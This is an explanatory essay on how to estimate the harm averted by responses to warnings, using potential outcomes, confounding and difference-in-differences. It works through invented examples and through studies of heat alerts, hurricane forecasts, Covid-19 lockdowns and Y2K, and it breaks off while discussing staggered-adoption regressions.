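# Estimating the Harm Averted by Responses to Warnings

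## What it means to say that harm was averted

Harm averted is the harm that would have happened if people had not acted, minus the harm that did happen. Estimating it belongs to causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. It is difficult because the first of these harms never occurs. Nassim Taleb illustrates this in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*. He imagines a legislator who pushes through a law requiring locked, bulletproof doors in every cockpit from September 10, 2001. The airlines pay heavily for the doors, and their staff dislike them. The attacks of September 11 never take place. Nobody honors the legislator, because nobody knows there was anything to prevent. The public, with help from the pilots, may well vote him out for wasting money, and he retires thinking he failed.

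The story works because readers know what happened that day without the doors, which the legislator's voters do not. But readers have never seen the day with the doors, and have to take Taleb's word that the law "would certainly have prevented 9/11". A few pages earlier he is more careful. He writes that if people had thought the attack conceivable, it would not have taken place, though something else might have, and he does not know what. So people in either world see one outcome and must infer the other.

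### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Take a single unit, which can be a person, a firm, a town or a country, over a stated period, and let Y be the amount of harm it suffers. Write Y(1) for the harm if the response happens and Y(0) for the harm if it does not, where the response is whatever people, firms or governments do because of a warning. Statisticians call these the two potential outcomes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, stress that they are two distinct variables and not two readings of the same one. Once the unit has responded, Y(1) is a fact and Y(0) is the counterfactual. Then

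$$\text{harm averted} = Y(0) - Y(1).$$

Harm averted is the harm that would have occurred without the response minus the harm that did occur. If a town would have had 20 house fires without the response and had 16 with it, the response averted 4. Most statistics texts subtract in the opposite order, but this order makes successful prevention a positive number. A negative number means that the response made things worse.

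Nobody can observe the outcomes of the same unit both with and without a treatment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is now its usual name. For example, a ten-year-old who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also have spent it on the old one. Holland adds that an effect is always relative to some alternative. An estimate of harm averted therefore needs a baseline for "without the response", such as no law, no warning or no reaction at all, and the estimate depends on which baseline is chosen.

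He sees two ways around the problem. A scientist in a laboratory assumes that a piece of equipment would behave today as it did yesterday, or that two specimens are alike, and uses one measurement in place of the missing one. A statistician estimates an average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single unit. Both rely on assumptions that researchers usually cannot test with the data. For a place that did respond, Y(1) is in the records, so every method of estimating harm averted is a way of estimating Y(0), whether from the same place in an earlier year, other places, a model or an informed guess.

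### Eight towns and a heater

Suppose a fire service warns that a popular electric heater can catch fire, and some towns respond with a drive to swap the heaters for safer ones. The table uses invented data to show the outcomes for every town both with and without a drive, which no real table could do.

| Town | Wiring | Fires last winter | Fires this winter without the drive, Y(0) | Fires this winter with the drive, Y(1) |
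|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | 26 | 20 | 16 |
| B | old | 24 | 18 | 14 |
| C | old | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| D | old | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| E | new | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| F | new | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| G | new | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| H | new | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The drive averts exactly 4 fires in each town that runs it. Last winter was cold, which added 6 fires in every town. The four towns with old wiring are the most worried, so they run the drive and the others do nothing.

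A before-and-after comparison uses last year's harm as this year's Y(0), which is correct only if nothing else that affects the harm has changed. The mayors of towns A to D see that their average fell from 23 fires last winter to 13 this winter, and they announce that the drive averted 10 fires per town. The drive averted 4 per town, and the milder weather accounts for the other 6.

A sceptic compares towns instead. Those that ran the drive averaged 13 fires this winter and those that did not averaged 7, so the drive appears to have *caused* 6 fires per town. Holland's algebra (with the sign turned round) shows where the error enters:

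$$\text{apparent} = \text{true} + \{E[Y(0)\mid\text{no response}] - E[Y(0)\mid\text{response}]\} = 4 + (7 - 17) = -6.$$

E stands for an average, and the bar means "among". The term in braces is the difference in harm that would have existed between the two groups anyway, and here it is large enough to reverse the sign of the answer.

A comparison is *confounded* when the groups or periods compared differ in something other than the response that also affects the harm, as with weather in the mayors' comparison and wiring in the sceptic's. For example, people carrying umbrellas have wetter shoes than people without them because people carry umbrellas on wet days.

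Suppose the fire service instead draws lots to choose which four towns run the drive. Both groups have the same winter, so the weather can't explain a difference between them, and a town's wiring no longer affects whether it runs the drive. There are 70 ways to pick four towns from eight, and the difference in fires between the groups averages exactly 4 across all of them. A single draw can still miss that average. Drawing A, D, F and G gives 4, but drawing A, B, E and H gives 2, and the two most extreme draws give −6 and 14. Random assignment removes the systematic error but leaves chance error, which shrinks as the number of towns grows.

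*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) uses an ideal experiment to show why this works. Coin tosses divide a very large population into a white group and a grey group. The white group gets the treatment, and 30% of its members die, compared with 60% of the untreated grey group. If the research assistants had misread their instructions and treated the grey group instead, the death rates for treated and untreated people would have been the same, because the coin tosses don't depend on anyone's health. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable, meaning that the outcome observed in one group can be used as the outcome the other would have had under the same treatment.

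*Identification* is the name for the assumptions under which data can reveal a causal effect and not merely a correlation. Flicking a switch shows that it controls the lamp only if the lamp was not already flickering by itself (the example is Holland's). Lots supply the main assumption by design. Without lots, the usual substitute is that among units alike in some recorded characteristics L, it was as good as random who responded. One then compares like with like and averages over the values of L:

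$$\text{average harm averted} = \sum_{l} P(L=l)\,\{E[Y\mid\text{no response},\,l] - E[Y\mid\text{response},\,l]\}.$$

As Wang and colleagues point out, this also requires that both choices occur at every value of L. The eight towns don't meet this requirement. All the old-wired towns joined in and all the new-wired towns stayed out, so an analyst who suspects the wiring can't adjust for it by comparing towns that have the same wiring but made different choices. This is a particular problem for warnings, because the better a warning reaches the places in danger, the fewer comparable places stay idle.

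### Averted for whom

An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, stated before anyone chooses a method. A parent who asks whether bicycle helmets work may be asking whether they reduce head injuries per fall or per year of riding, and the answers can differ if children ride more boldly in helmets. For responses to warnings, the natural estimand is usually the average of Y(0) − Y(1) among the units that responded. This can differ from the average over all units, because the units that respond may have the most to gain.

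Either way, it is an average, which can conceal opposite effects on different people. Hernán and Robins imagine a family of 20 in which 10 would die with a heart transplant and 10 without one. The average effect is zero, yet the operation would save six of them and kill six others. Even a perfect experiment would not reveal this. As Wu and Wang (2026) explain in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, randomisation shows how outcomes are distributed with the treatment and how they are distributed without it, but not how the two pair up within individuals. In the experiment above, 30 people per hundred died with the treatment and 60 without it. The treatment may have saved 30 people in every hundred and harmed nobody, or it may have saved 60 and killed 30 who would otherwise have lived. The data would be identical, and we could conclude that the first happened only by making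 a further assumption, such as that the treatment never kills anyone. A figure for lives saved is therefore usually a net figure.

An estimate can also measure either the effect of a kind of action in general or its effect on one past occasion. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you 10,000 dollars for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling tails is no better as a policy, but on that flip it would have won you 10,000 dollars. Similarly, the legislator's doors avert next to nothing on days when nobody tries to hijack an airliner, but they avert a catastrophe on the one morning when hijackers set out. A regulator weighing the cost of the doors needs the long-run average across all days, with the rare hijackings counted at their proper frequency. An inquiry into that morning needs the harm averted on that day, which is harder to estimate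 because it depends on what else was true at the time.

### When the comparison is itself affected

So far each town's fires have depended only on what that town did. *Interference* means that one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. For example, a child whose classmates have all had the measles vaccine is safer whether or not she has had it herself. If she is used as the unvaccinated comparison, her low risk is taken as Y(0), and the estimate of the harm the vaccine averted is too small. Interference also makes the definition of averted harm ambiguous because, as Hernán and Robins note, "the outcome without treatment" has no single value until one says what everybody else did.

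*Displacement* is harm moving to another place, target or tool when one route closes, as when a burglar who meets a new lock tries the house next door. It usually makes the response look more effective than it was. Suppose two streets would each have 10 burglaries a year. One street fits locks and drops to 6, but the other four burglaries move to the second street, which rises to 14. Comparing the streets suggests that the locks averted 8 burglaries, but they averted none, because the total is still 20. Taleb's remark that something else might have happened on September 11 is a concern about displacement. If the plotters had a second plan, the full toll of the attacks overstates the harm the doors would have averted.

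*Anticipation* is a change in behaviour before a measure formally takes effect, as when drivers slow down on a road in the week before its speed camera goes live. The "before" period then includes some of the response, so a before-and-after comparison underestimates the measure's effect.

Another problem, which can be just as serious, is that Y(1) is well defined only if the response is one specific thing. Suppose town A replaced every heater and town B posted leaflets, but the records list both as having run a drive. The effect of the drive is then an average over two different policies, which is of little use to a third town.

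### Warnings that make themselves false

A warning here means a public statement that a harm is likely *unless something is done*. It is a claim about Y(0), but if people act on it, they observe Y(1). A forecaster who predicts a disaster and is believed can therefore make the prediction fail, which is usually called a self-defeating prophecy. Taleb applies this idea to the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, arguing that if people had expected it, fewer of them would have lived on those coasts, a warning system would have been in place, and the tsunami would not have done the damage it did.

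An uneventful outcome therefore fits two stories. In one the danger was real and the response dealt with it. In the other the warning was mistaken and the response was a waste. Hindsight pushes people towards the second story for psychological reasons too, but the logical difficulty would remain for a judge with no biases at all. Call the stories S (sound warning, working response) and M (mistaken warning). By Bayes' rule,

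$$\frac{P(S\mid\text{quiet})}{P(M\mid\text{quiet})} = \frac{P(S)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(\text{quiet}\mid S)}{P(\text{quiet}\mid M)}.$$

A quiet outcome changes the odds only through the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. It favours one story only to the extent that it was more probable under that story than under the other. If it was equally probable under both, the odds do not change.

A third possibility, often left out of public argument, is that the danger was real, the response was useless and people were lucky. Suppose, for illustration, that the warning was of a 10% chance of disaster each year, that an effective response would cut this to 1%, that the chance was zero if the warning was mistaken, and that the years are independent.

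| Story | Chance of one quiet year | Chance of twenty quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Danger real, response works | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Danger real, response useless | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| No danger | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One quiet year barely separates the three explanations. Twenty quiet years are strong evidence against the idea that the response was useless, putting it behind the idea that the response worked by nearly seven to one. But the dispute is normally between "the response worked" and "no danger", and the ratio of the first to the second after twenty years is still 0.82. Someone who began at even odds would end at about 45 to 55, leaning slightly towards "no danger". More quiet years can't shift the odds back towards the response, because quiet was certain if there was no danger.

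An observation could change the odds if it were more likely under one story than the other. Suppose that on September 11 a flight crew had reported several men trying to force the locked cockpit door. If the chance of such a report was one in five with a plot and one in a thousand without one, the likelihood ratio would be 200, and a voter who had started at even odds would be more than 99% sure that the legislator had been right about the danger.

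## The effect of a warning and the effect of the response

After a heatwave with few deaths, the health department says its alert saved lives. Residents may credit their own decision to keep out of the sun, while the council credits its order closing building sites in the afternoon. Each is comparing the same week with a different counterfactual, so their claims are about different estimands.

The baseline for the harm averted by the warning is a world without the warning, in which people take whatever care they would have taken anyway. The baseline for the harm averted by everything people did is a world in which nobody reacts to the danger. The baseline for the harm averted by one official measure is a world without that measure but with the warning and all the voluntary caution.

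### One heatwave, several answers

In an invented city, 20% of households spend the afternoon somewhere cool on any very hot day. An alert raises the share to 35%, and deaths in the heatwave fall from 100 to 94. We assume for now that both death tolls are known. If the alert acts only through this precaution, the increase of 15 percentage points averted 6 deaths, or 0.4 deaths per point. If every point averts the same number of deaths, we can calculate the deaths at any other share.

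| Uptake | Deaths | Which world this is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 108 | Nobody takes the precaution |
| 20% | 100 | No alert |
| 35% | 94 | The alert, as it happened |
| 100% | 68 | Everybody takes the precaution |

The alert averted 6 deaths. The precaution, as people practised it, averted 14, including 8 that it would have averted without the alert. It would avert 40 if everyone took it. A press release about "lives saved by keeping cool" could use any of these numbers, and the largest is nearly seven times the smallest.

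If the council then adds an order that raises uptake from 35% to 45%, deaths fall from 94 to 90, so the order averts 4. If it had issued the same order without the alert, and uptake had still reached 45%, the order would have averted 10, because it would also have compelled the people whom the alert persuaded. The order's share of the credit therefore depends on what else is already in place.

The figure of 6 comes directly from comparing deaths with and without the alert, but the 14 and the 40 depend on the two assumptions. Economists call the alert an *instrument* for the precaution, and the assumption that it affects deaths only through the precaution the *exclusion restriction*. Suppose the alert also prompts the ambulance service to put on extra crews, who save 3 of the 6. The additional uptake then averted only 3 deaths, or 0.2 per point. The precaution as practised averted 7 deaths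 and full uptake would avert 20, half the earlier estimates, although the alert still averted 6.

Even without the extra crews, the other assumption, linearity, may fail. The 20% who keep cool on any hot day may be the frailest households, with the most to gain. If each percentage point of uptake among them averts 1 death, each of the next 15 averts 0.4 as before, and each of the remaining 65 averts 0.2, then the precaution as practised averted 26 deaths, and full uptake would avert 39. If the habitual 20% were instead healthy but cautious households with nothing to gain, the precaution as practised would have averted only 6. The records would be identical in both cases, because nobody has observed this city at 0% uptake. A small effect of an alert is therefore weak evidence that the precaution is useless, since most of the people who needed to act may already have been doing so.

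### Heat alerts and hurricane forecasts

Real studies of warnings have to estimate that figure of 100. A comparison of days with and without a heat alert is confounded because forecasters issue alerts on the worst days.

Philadelphia set up a heat warning system in 1995. The city did not issue a warning on every dangerously hot day, so Ebi, Teisberg and colleagues (2004), in *Heat Watch/Warning Systems Save Lives*, could use a regression to compare excess deaths among people aged 65 and over on warned and unwarned days, allowing for the weather. They estimated that a warning saved about 2.6 lives for each day it covered, counting the three days after it ended, and 117 lives in total between 1995 and 1998. But a warning also set off home visits, a telephone helpline and extra emergency staffing, much like the ambulance crews in the example. The estimate of 117 is for the whole package, and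 the benefit of keeping cool cannot be separated from it.

Weinberger, Zanobetti and colleagues (2018) were more sceptical in *Effectiveness of National Weather Service Heat Alerts in Preventing Mortality in 20 US Cities*, and their design is cleaner. Because forecasts are imperfect, some days had a heat alert and other equally hot days did not. The researchers compared death rates on these days in 20 cities from 2001 to 2006, adjusting for the heat index (a measure that combines temperature and humidity) and the time of year. Across all the cities, the death rate was 0.5% lower with an alert, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% lower to 1.9% higher. Philadelphia was the only city with a statistically significant benefit. Its death rate was 4.4% lower with an alert, which amounts to about 45 deaths averted a year (confidence interval 3 to 84) if the association is causal.

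The Philadelphia result could be luck. If alerts did nothing anywhere, the chance that at least one of 20 cities would show a significant benefit is about 40%, treating the cities as independent. But luck is a less likely explanation for Philadelphia than for an arbitrary city, because earlier researchers had reported a benefit there and the city is known for doing a lot when it issues a warning. I read the two studies together as modest evidence that a warning with services attached can save lives, and as little reason to expect much from an announcement alone.

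Even if alerts truly had no effect in the other cities, that would not show that the precautions are ineffective. People can feel that it is hot, so many of them will drink water and stay indoors on an equally hot day without an alert, and the baseline includes all of that care.

Hurricanes are different in this respect because people cannot feel the wind a day ahead. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) compared forecasts for major US hurricanes since 2005 with the conditions each county experienced. A higher forecast wind speed led to more spending on protection before landfall. Damage and rebuilding costs were higher where forecasters had underestimated the wind. From these results, they calculated that improvements in forecasting since 2007 had cut the total cost of a hurricane, including the cost of protection, by 19%, or about $5 billion, on average.

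The study's baseline is a world with the less accurate hurricane forecasts of 2007. The value of having forecasts at all is separate and presumably much larger, but the study cannot estimate it because every county in the data had forecasts. Both this study and Weinberger's use forecasters' mistakes as a rough substitute for random assignment. This method requires warnings that are sometimes wrong or missing, which also happens with air-quality alerts near the official threshold but not with a drug warning that reaches every doctor on the same day.

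### Three million deaths in eleven countries

In the spring of 2020, warnings about Covid-19, private fear and legal orders arrived within a few weeks of one another. *Estimating the Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of their effect. It estimates that 3.1 million deaths were averted in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 3.5 million.

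They worked backwards from deaths, because early case counts missed most infections. Their model turns each day's infections into later deaths, using an assumed fatality rate and an assumed delay. New infections depend on recent infections and on the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. In simplified form, each country starts at its own value R₀, and then

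$$R_t = R_0\,e^{-(\alpha_1 x_{1t} + \alpha_2 x_{2t} + \dots)},$$

where each x switches from 0 to 1 on the day a particular measure begins, such as school closure, a ban on public events or a lockdown. The α's are the strengths of the measures, and the fitting procedure chooses them to reproduce the recorded deaths. To get the counterfactual, one sets every x to 0 and runs the epidemic again. R then stays at R₀ for good, and new infections slow down only as the virus runs out of people to infect. On that baseline about 3.2 million people would have died, against the roughly 130,000 who did.

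The 11 countries have some 375 million inhabitants, so 3.2 million deaths is nearly 0.9% of everybody. At a fatality rate of around 1%, that means most of the population catching the virus by early May, and doing so while they go on commuting, eating out and visiting their grandparents exactly as they had in January. Nobody believes this would have happened. Flaxman and colleagues did not either: their article calls the no-intervention model illustrative and grants that R would have fallen without government action, so that the model overstates the deaths. Their 3.1 million is therefore closer to an estimate for everything people did than to one for what governments ordered, though people often quote it as the number of lives that lockdowns saved. (Anyone estimating the deaths that vaccines averted also has to decide how cautious people would have been without them.)

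Another dispute is over how the model explains the fall in transmission. Flaxman and colleagues attributed most of the fall to lockdown, which they estimated had cut R by 81%. Critics objected that the model left little room for any other answer. Wood, Wit and colleagues point out in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2025) that R in this model can change only on the date of a government measure. If people choose to stay at home in the week before a lockdown, the model has to attribute the effect to a government measure. The model also classed Sweden's last measure as a lockdown, although Sweden never issued a stay-at-home order.

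They also object that the model holds R constant after lockdown. R should dip and then partly recover, because infections die out among people at home and a growing share of the remaining infections is among key workers, who still meet others. When Wood refitted the English data with a smooth curve for R instead of steps, the results showed infections falling before the lockdown began. Pieter Streicher and Alex Broadbent noted in the discussion of Wood and colleagues that the Imperial College group's own estimates had shifted in the same direction. In the 2020 article, R in the UK falls from about 4 to 0.7 on the day of the lockdown, but in a 2021 paper from the group, R in London had already reached 0.7 by the day the government announced the lockdown.

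The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Flaxman and his co-author Samir Bhatt about a study by Bendavid and colleagues, and posted their replies in Gelman (2021), *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* The study looked at the growth of cases in ten countries, using Sweden and South Korea for comparison because they had issued no mandatory stay-at-home or business-closure orders. It found no clear additional benefit from such orders in any country. Flaxman replied that failing to find an effect in noisy data is not the same as finding that there is none, and that by then the effects of second and third lockdowns were visible to the naked eye. Bhatt objected to the use of case counts, since South Korea tested widely from the outset while the UK tested mainly suspected cases in hospital. He also conceded that separating the effects of mandatory and voluntary measures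 was still very difficult with the data available.

I think that concession matters more than the argument over case counts. Bendavid and colleagues estimated what the strictest orders added to milder measures and to the caution people were already taking. The baseline for Flaxman's 3.1 million includes neither, so both results could be right. Gelman wrote that "the virus doesn't care what the law is, it just cares what people do". He argues that if people are already staying at home, an order to do so may have little effect on the epidemic. By the same reasoning, it does little extra damage to the economy.

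### Orders and caution

Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to measure the effects of the warning and the response separately. They used mobile-phone records of visits to more than 2 million American businesses, and compared businesses in the same local economy but on opposite sides of a state or county boundary, where only one side had a shutdown order. People on both sides had much the same news and faced much the same risk from the virus, so the difference between them should be the effect of the order. Total visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions explained 7.

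Other details support their reading. Visits began to drop before the orders took effect, and they fell further in counties that had reported more deaths. Customers also moved from crowded shops to quieter ones of the same kind, though no order required this. When states lifted their orders, the repeal raised visits by a similarly modest amount.

Orders may have produced more than 7/60 of the health benefit, because the study counts visits to businesses, and a visit to a packed bar spreads more virus than a visit to a garden centre. An order in one county is also a signal to the next one that the danger is serious. If it keeps people at home on both sides of the boundary, the comparison misses that part of its effect, a problem called interference. The split also differs by outcome. Nicholas Irons, responding to Wood and colleagues, cited a study by Gupta and colleagues in which government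 policies explained 60% of the fall in the American employment rate that spring. A closure order can put a waiter out of work even if most of his customers had already stopped coming.

### When did infections turn?

If voluntary caution caused most of the decline in infections, they should have begun to fall before the lockdown orders. Deaths in country after country rose until the lockdown and fell after it, but Wood and colleagues argue that this pattern would have appeared whatever effect lockdowns had. Governments impose a lockdown as a last resort while deaths are still rising, and every wave ends eventually. Deaths also lag infections by weeks, so they would have kept rising for a while after infections began to fall.

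To find the turning point they reconstruct the infections from the deaths:

$$E(\text{deaths on day } t) = \sum_{d} (\text{fatal infections on day } t-d)\,\pi(d).$$

Here π(d) is the probability that a fatal infection takes d days to kill, with a median of about 23 days. The method estimates a smooth curve of daily infections that would produce the recorded deaths. Across ten European countries, the peak in infections coincided with a lockdown in only two cases, the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one. In the other cases, infections peaked before the lockdown or fell without a full lockdown. Wood and colleagues conclude that full lockdowns were largely unnecessary for reversing the waves, but accept that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster afterwards.

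The method is vulnerable because it fits a smooth curve, which cannot change direction abruptly and so starts to bend too early. Paul Birrell, Joel Kandiah and Daniela De Angelis simulated an epidemic in which transmission dropped suddenly on the day of lockdown, so that infections peaked on exactly that day. When they applied the method to the simulated deaths, it placed the peak four to five days too early. Wood had tested for this problem in earlier work and judged the timing sound. Wood and colleagues also checked the timing separately, using a survey that asked people in England with Covid antibodies when their symptoms had started. The survey also puts the peak before the lockdown, though it relies on people's memories. When Birrell's group applied the method region by region, infections in London had clearly started falling before the lockdown, but in the North-East and Yorkshire the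 estimate of R was still above 1 when it began.

An early peak would not show that people acted independently of government, either. Zhou Fang observed in the same discussion that people were widely discussing lockdowns before the British order of 23 March, and that public transport use had already dropped sharply a week earlier. Some of this was anticipation of the order, and some was a response to official advice or to the news from Italy. Sunetra Gupta suggested that growing immunity could have made infections start to fall with little change in behaviour. A survey found antibodies in only 6% of people in England by mid-July 2020, which makes that hard to believe, though Gupta argues that such tests miss many past infections because antibodies fade.

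### A peak is not a death toll

Even if Wood and colleagues are right about every date, the number of deaths that the lockdown averted is still uncertain, because it depends on how quickly infections would have fallen without it. Oliver Johnson illustrated this in his response to Wood and colleagues, using the English lockdown of early 2021. Deaths fell by about 28% a week, and 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. If deaths had fallen by 10% a week instead, the epidemic would still have been shrinking, but 65,100 people would have died. Johnson says the 10% is hypothetical, but the difference of about 31,000 deaths arises without any change in the date of the peak.

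De Angelis's group estimated the effect of the first lockdown by running their model forward with transmission held at its level just before the order. Compared with that baseline, the lockdown averted an estimated 178,000 deaths in England, with an interval from 124,000 to 236,000. The estimate was about 2,700 for London, where infections were already declining, and nearly 46,000 for the North-East and Yorkshire.

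This baseline is far more realistic than one where nobody reacts, because it includes all the caution that people had adopted by 23 March. But it also assumes that their caution would not have changed after that date. People might well have become more careful as deaths mounted, in which case the figure of 178,000 is too high. Or they might have tired of being careful, or decided that a government which had issued no order could not be very worried, in which case it is too low. Past infection data can't settle which, because they don't show how people would have behaved that spring without an order.

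Wood and colleagues themselves return to the older baseline for an upper bound. They subtract the recorded deaths from the 500,000 British deaths that modellers had predicted with minimal mitigation, and get about 300,000 lives potentially saved by all the measures together. Louise Dyson, a former government modelling adviser, called it naive to calculate the lives saved by lockdown this way, since the public's reaction, the strain on hospitals, new variants and vaccines would all have changed what happened without one. She also noted that removing the lockdown order would have meant removing the financial support that came with it, and some people who were staying at home voluntarily could not have afforded to continue.

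## Comparing places that acted at different times

In the late 1990s, engineers and officials warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a machine could read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate an age or a debt, or stop working. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) estimates that organisations spent roughly $300 billion to $500 billion on the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. In the new year, some bus-ticket machines jammed and someone was billed $91,250 for an overdue video, but there were very few serious disruptions.

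Everybody faced the same deadline, but some places prepared much less than others. The outcomes in those places seem to offer a simple estimate of what would have happened elsewhere with as little preparation.

### Italy and the millennium bug

The economist John Quiggin made this comparison for Y2K in *The Y2K scare* (2005) and concluded that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a quasi-official British task force advised travellers to stay away from the country around the new year. Yet Italy had hardly any trouble, and the same was true of small businesses and schools that had not prepared. In American surveys before the date change, over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin infers that most organisations could have waited for things to break and then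 repaired them, a policy known as "fix on failure".

He also argues from timing. Many accounting systems entered financial year 2000 during 1999, when the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur. About twice as many should then have occurred in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. This argument is weaker, because many organisations had made their repairs by then and the most frightening predictions concerned control chips in power stations and factories, not accounting systems.

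The usual reply to the Italian comparison is that the people who prepared also protected the people who didn't, which is called interference. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, published in The Conversation, makes this argument most plainly, explaining that suppliers released corrected software worldwide. Suppose two countries would each have 100 serious failures if nobody repaired anything. One repairs its systems and has 5. The other does little beyond installing the corrected software and has 10. Comparing the two suggests that the repairs averted 5 failures, but they averted 185 across both countries.

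There is good evidence that repair work in some countries helped others. According to the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), experts in 1996 expected to pay $1 to $2 per line to repair business software, but automated tools cut this to a few pennies. Those who started late could also skip devices that others had already tested and found harmless. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, adds that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids and pipelines. When Italy's Y2K coordinator began checking with key utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with them for some time without anyone telling the government.

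Italy had also spent far more than its critics and admirers supposed. The widely repeated figure of £1.6 million covered only the running costs of the coordination office, as Gartner explained in Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* Thomas reproduces estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. (Telephone lines are a crude stand-in for the number of computer systems.) The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because Americans started earlier. Still, the comparison is between the full American effort and something like half of it.

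The outcome data are poor as well. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists Australia, Britain and Germany among 32 countries that reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services were reporting incidents in them. Under-reporting could hide many small faults, though almost certainly not a national blackout.

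Quiggin responded to the claim that Italy benefited from American work. He argued that borrowed tools shouldn't have helped much if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking. And if borrowing did work, he asked why Australia hadn't done the same.

That last question is hard to dismiss, but it concerns a different baseline. For one country deciding what to spend in 1998, the relevant baseline was a world in which American companies were already repairing their systems and their suppliers' products. Italy's experience is decent evidence that less spending would have been enough in that world, but almost no evidence about a world in which nobody repaired anything, because no such world existed. Not everyone could have waited for others to make repairs first.

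Some engineers tested unrepaired systems by setting the clocks forward. Thomas describes a 1997 case at a Chrysler factory where the security system locked everyone in or out, and a Swedish nuclear plant where the reactor's computers shut it down. He led Deloitte's Y2K consulting and has a reputation to defend, but these are concrete results. Other tests support the sceptics' view. Kraft examined 832 industrial controllers and found date functions in about 83. Roughly three of those, or 4%, had a fault. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem notes that predictions of the failure rate for embedded chips dropped from 2–3% to 0.001% within a year.

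"Fix on failure" also depends on somebody noticing the failure. From January 2000 a computer program in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor noticed how many affected babies were being born. Quiggin made an exception for critical systems that had to be available continuously, but this program stayed available while giving wrong results. The warning about chips was greatly exaggerated and some of the spending was surely wasted, but the comparison with Italy cannot show how much harm the world's repairs averted.

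### Subtracting the change elsewhere

Y2K offers only an "after". If records of harm go back to before the response, one can compare changes instead of levels. This is *difference-in-differences*:

$$\delta = (\bar Y_{T,\text{after}} - \bar Y_{T,\text{before}}) - (\bar Y_{C,\text{after}} - \bar Y_{C,\text{before}}).$$

T is the group that responded, C is the comparison group, and each Ȳ is average harm. A negative δ means harm fell more, or rose less, where people responded. The estimate of harm averted is −δ.

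The eight towns with the dangerous heaters show why this helps. In the towns that ran a drive, average fires fell from 23 to 13, a drop of 10. In the others they fell from 13 to 7, a drop of 6, because the winter was milder. The difference between the drops is 4, which is exactly how many fires the drive averted on average. The mayors' comparison gave 10 and the sceptic's gave −6. Subtracting each town's earlier fires removes the effect of the old wiring, and then subtracting the change in the other towns removes the effect of the weather.

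The method works there because the mild winter prevented the same number of fires everywhere. In general it needs *parallel trends*, meaning that without the response, average harm in the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

$$E[Y_{\text{after}}(0)-Y_{\text{before}}(0)\mid T] = E[Y_{\text{after}}(0)-Y_{\text{before}}(0)\mid C].$$

The groups may start at different levels, but nobody can check the equation directly because its left-hand side contains the missing outcome. Whether the equation holds also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the mild winter had cut fires by 30% everywhere instead of by 6 per town. Fires per town would have fallen by 6.9 where the wiring was old and by 3.9 elsewhere, so a drive that had no effect would appear to avert 3 fires per town. An analyst comparing percentage changes would have correctly estimated zero.

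Researchers usually check whether harm moved in parallel across the groups before the response. Divergence weakens the comparison, while parallel movement supports it but doesn't prove that the groups would have stayed parallel without the response. The method is particularly risky for responses to warnings, because places often act just after an unusually bad year. If their harm would have fallen back towards normal anyway, the estimate wrongly includes that fall as an effect of the response.

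### When everyone acts in the end

Governments seldom act in two neat groups. One state passes a law, another copies it two years later, and so on, which economists call *staggered adoption*. For years the standard practice was a *two-way fixed-effects* regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

α is a constant for each state, λ is a constant for each period, D is 1 when the law is in force and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remainder. With two states, two periods and one law, β equals δ. When states adopt the law at different times, β can be badly wrong, even if trends are parallel and the data contain no noise.

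Without the law, two hypothetical states would each have had harm of 100 in every period. State A adopts the law in period 2 and state B adopts it in period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 90 (law) | 70 (law) |
| State B | 100 | 100 | 90 (law) |

The law reduces harm by 10 in A's first period under it, by 30 in A's second, and by 10 in B's first. The average reduction is about 16.7, but the regression gives 0.

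With only two states, β depends only on the gap between them. A's harm minus B's is 0 in period 1, −10 in period 2 and −20 in period 3. The states have the same legal position in periods 1 and 3 (neither has the law, then both have it), and the gap in those periods averages −10. The gap is also −10 in period 2, when only A has the law, which leaves the regression no difference to attribute to the law.

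The regression's estimate of zero is the equally weighted average of two simple comparisons. From period 1 to period 2, A changes by −10 while B, which doesn't have the law yet, doesn't change, so the estimated effect is −10. From period 2 to period 3, B adopts the law and changes by −10, while A changes by −20 because its law is still taking hold. Comparing B with A then gives +10, as though the law had done harm in B.

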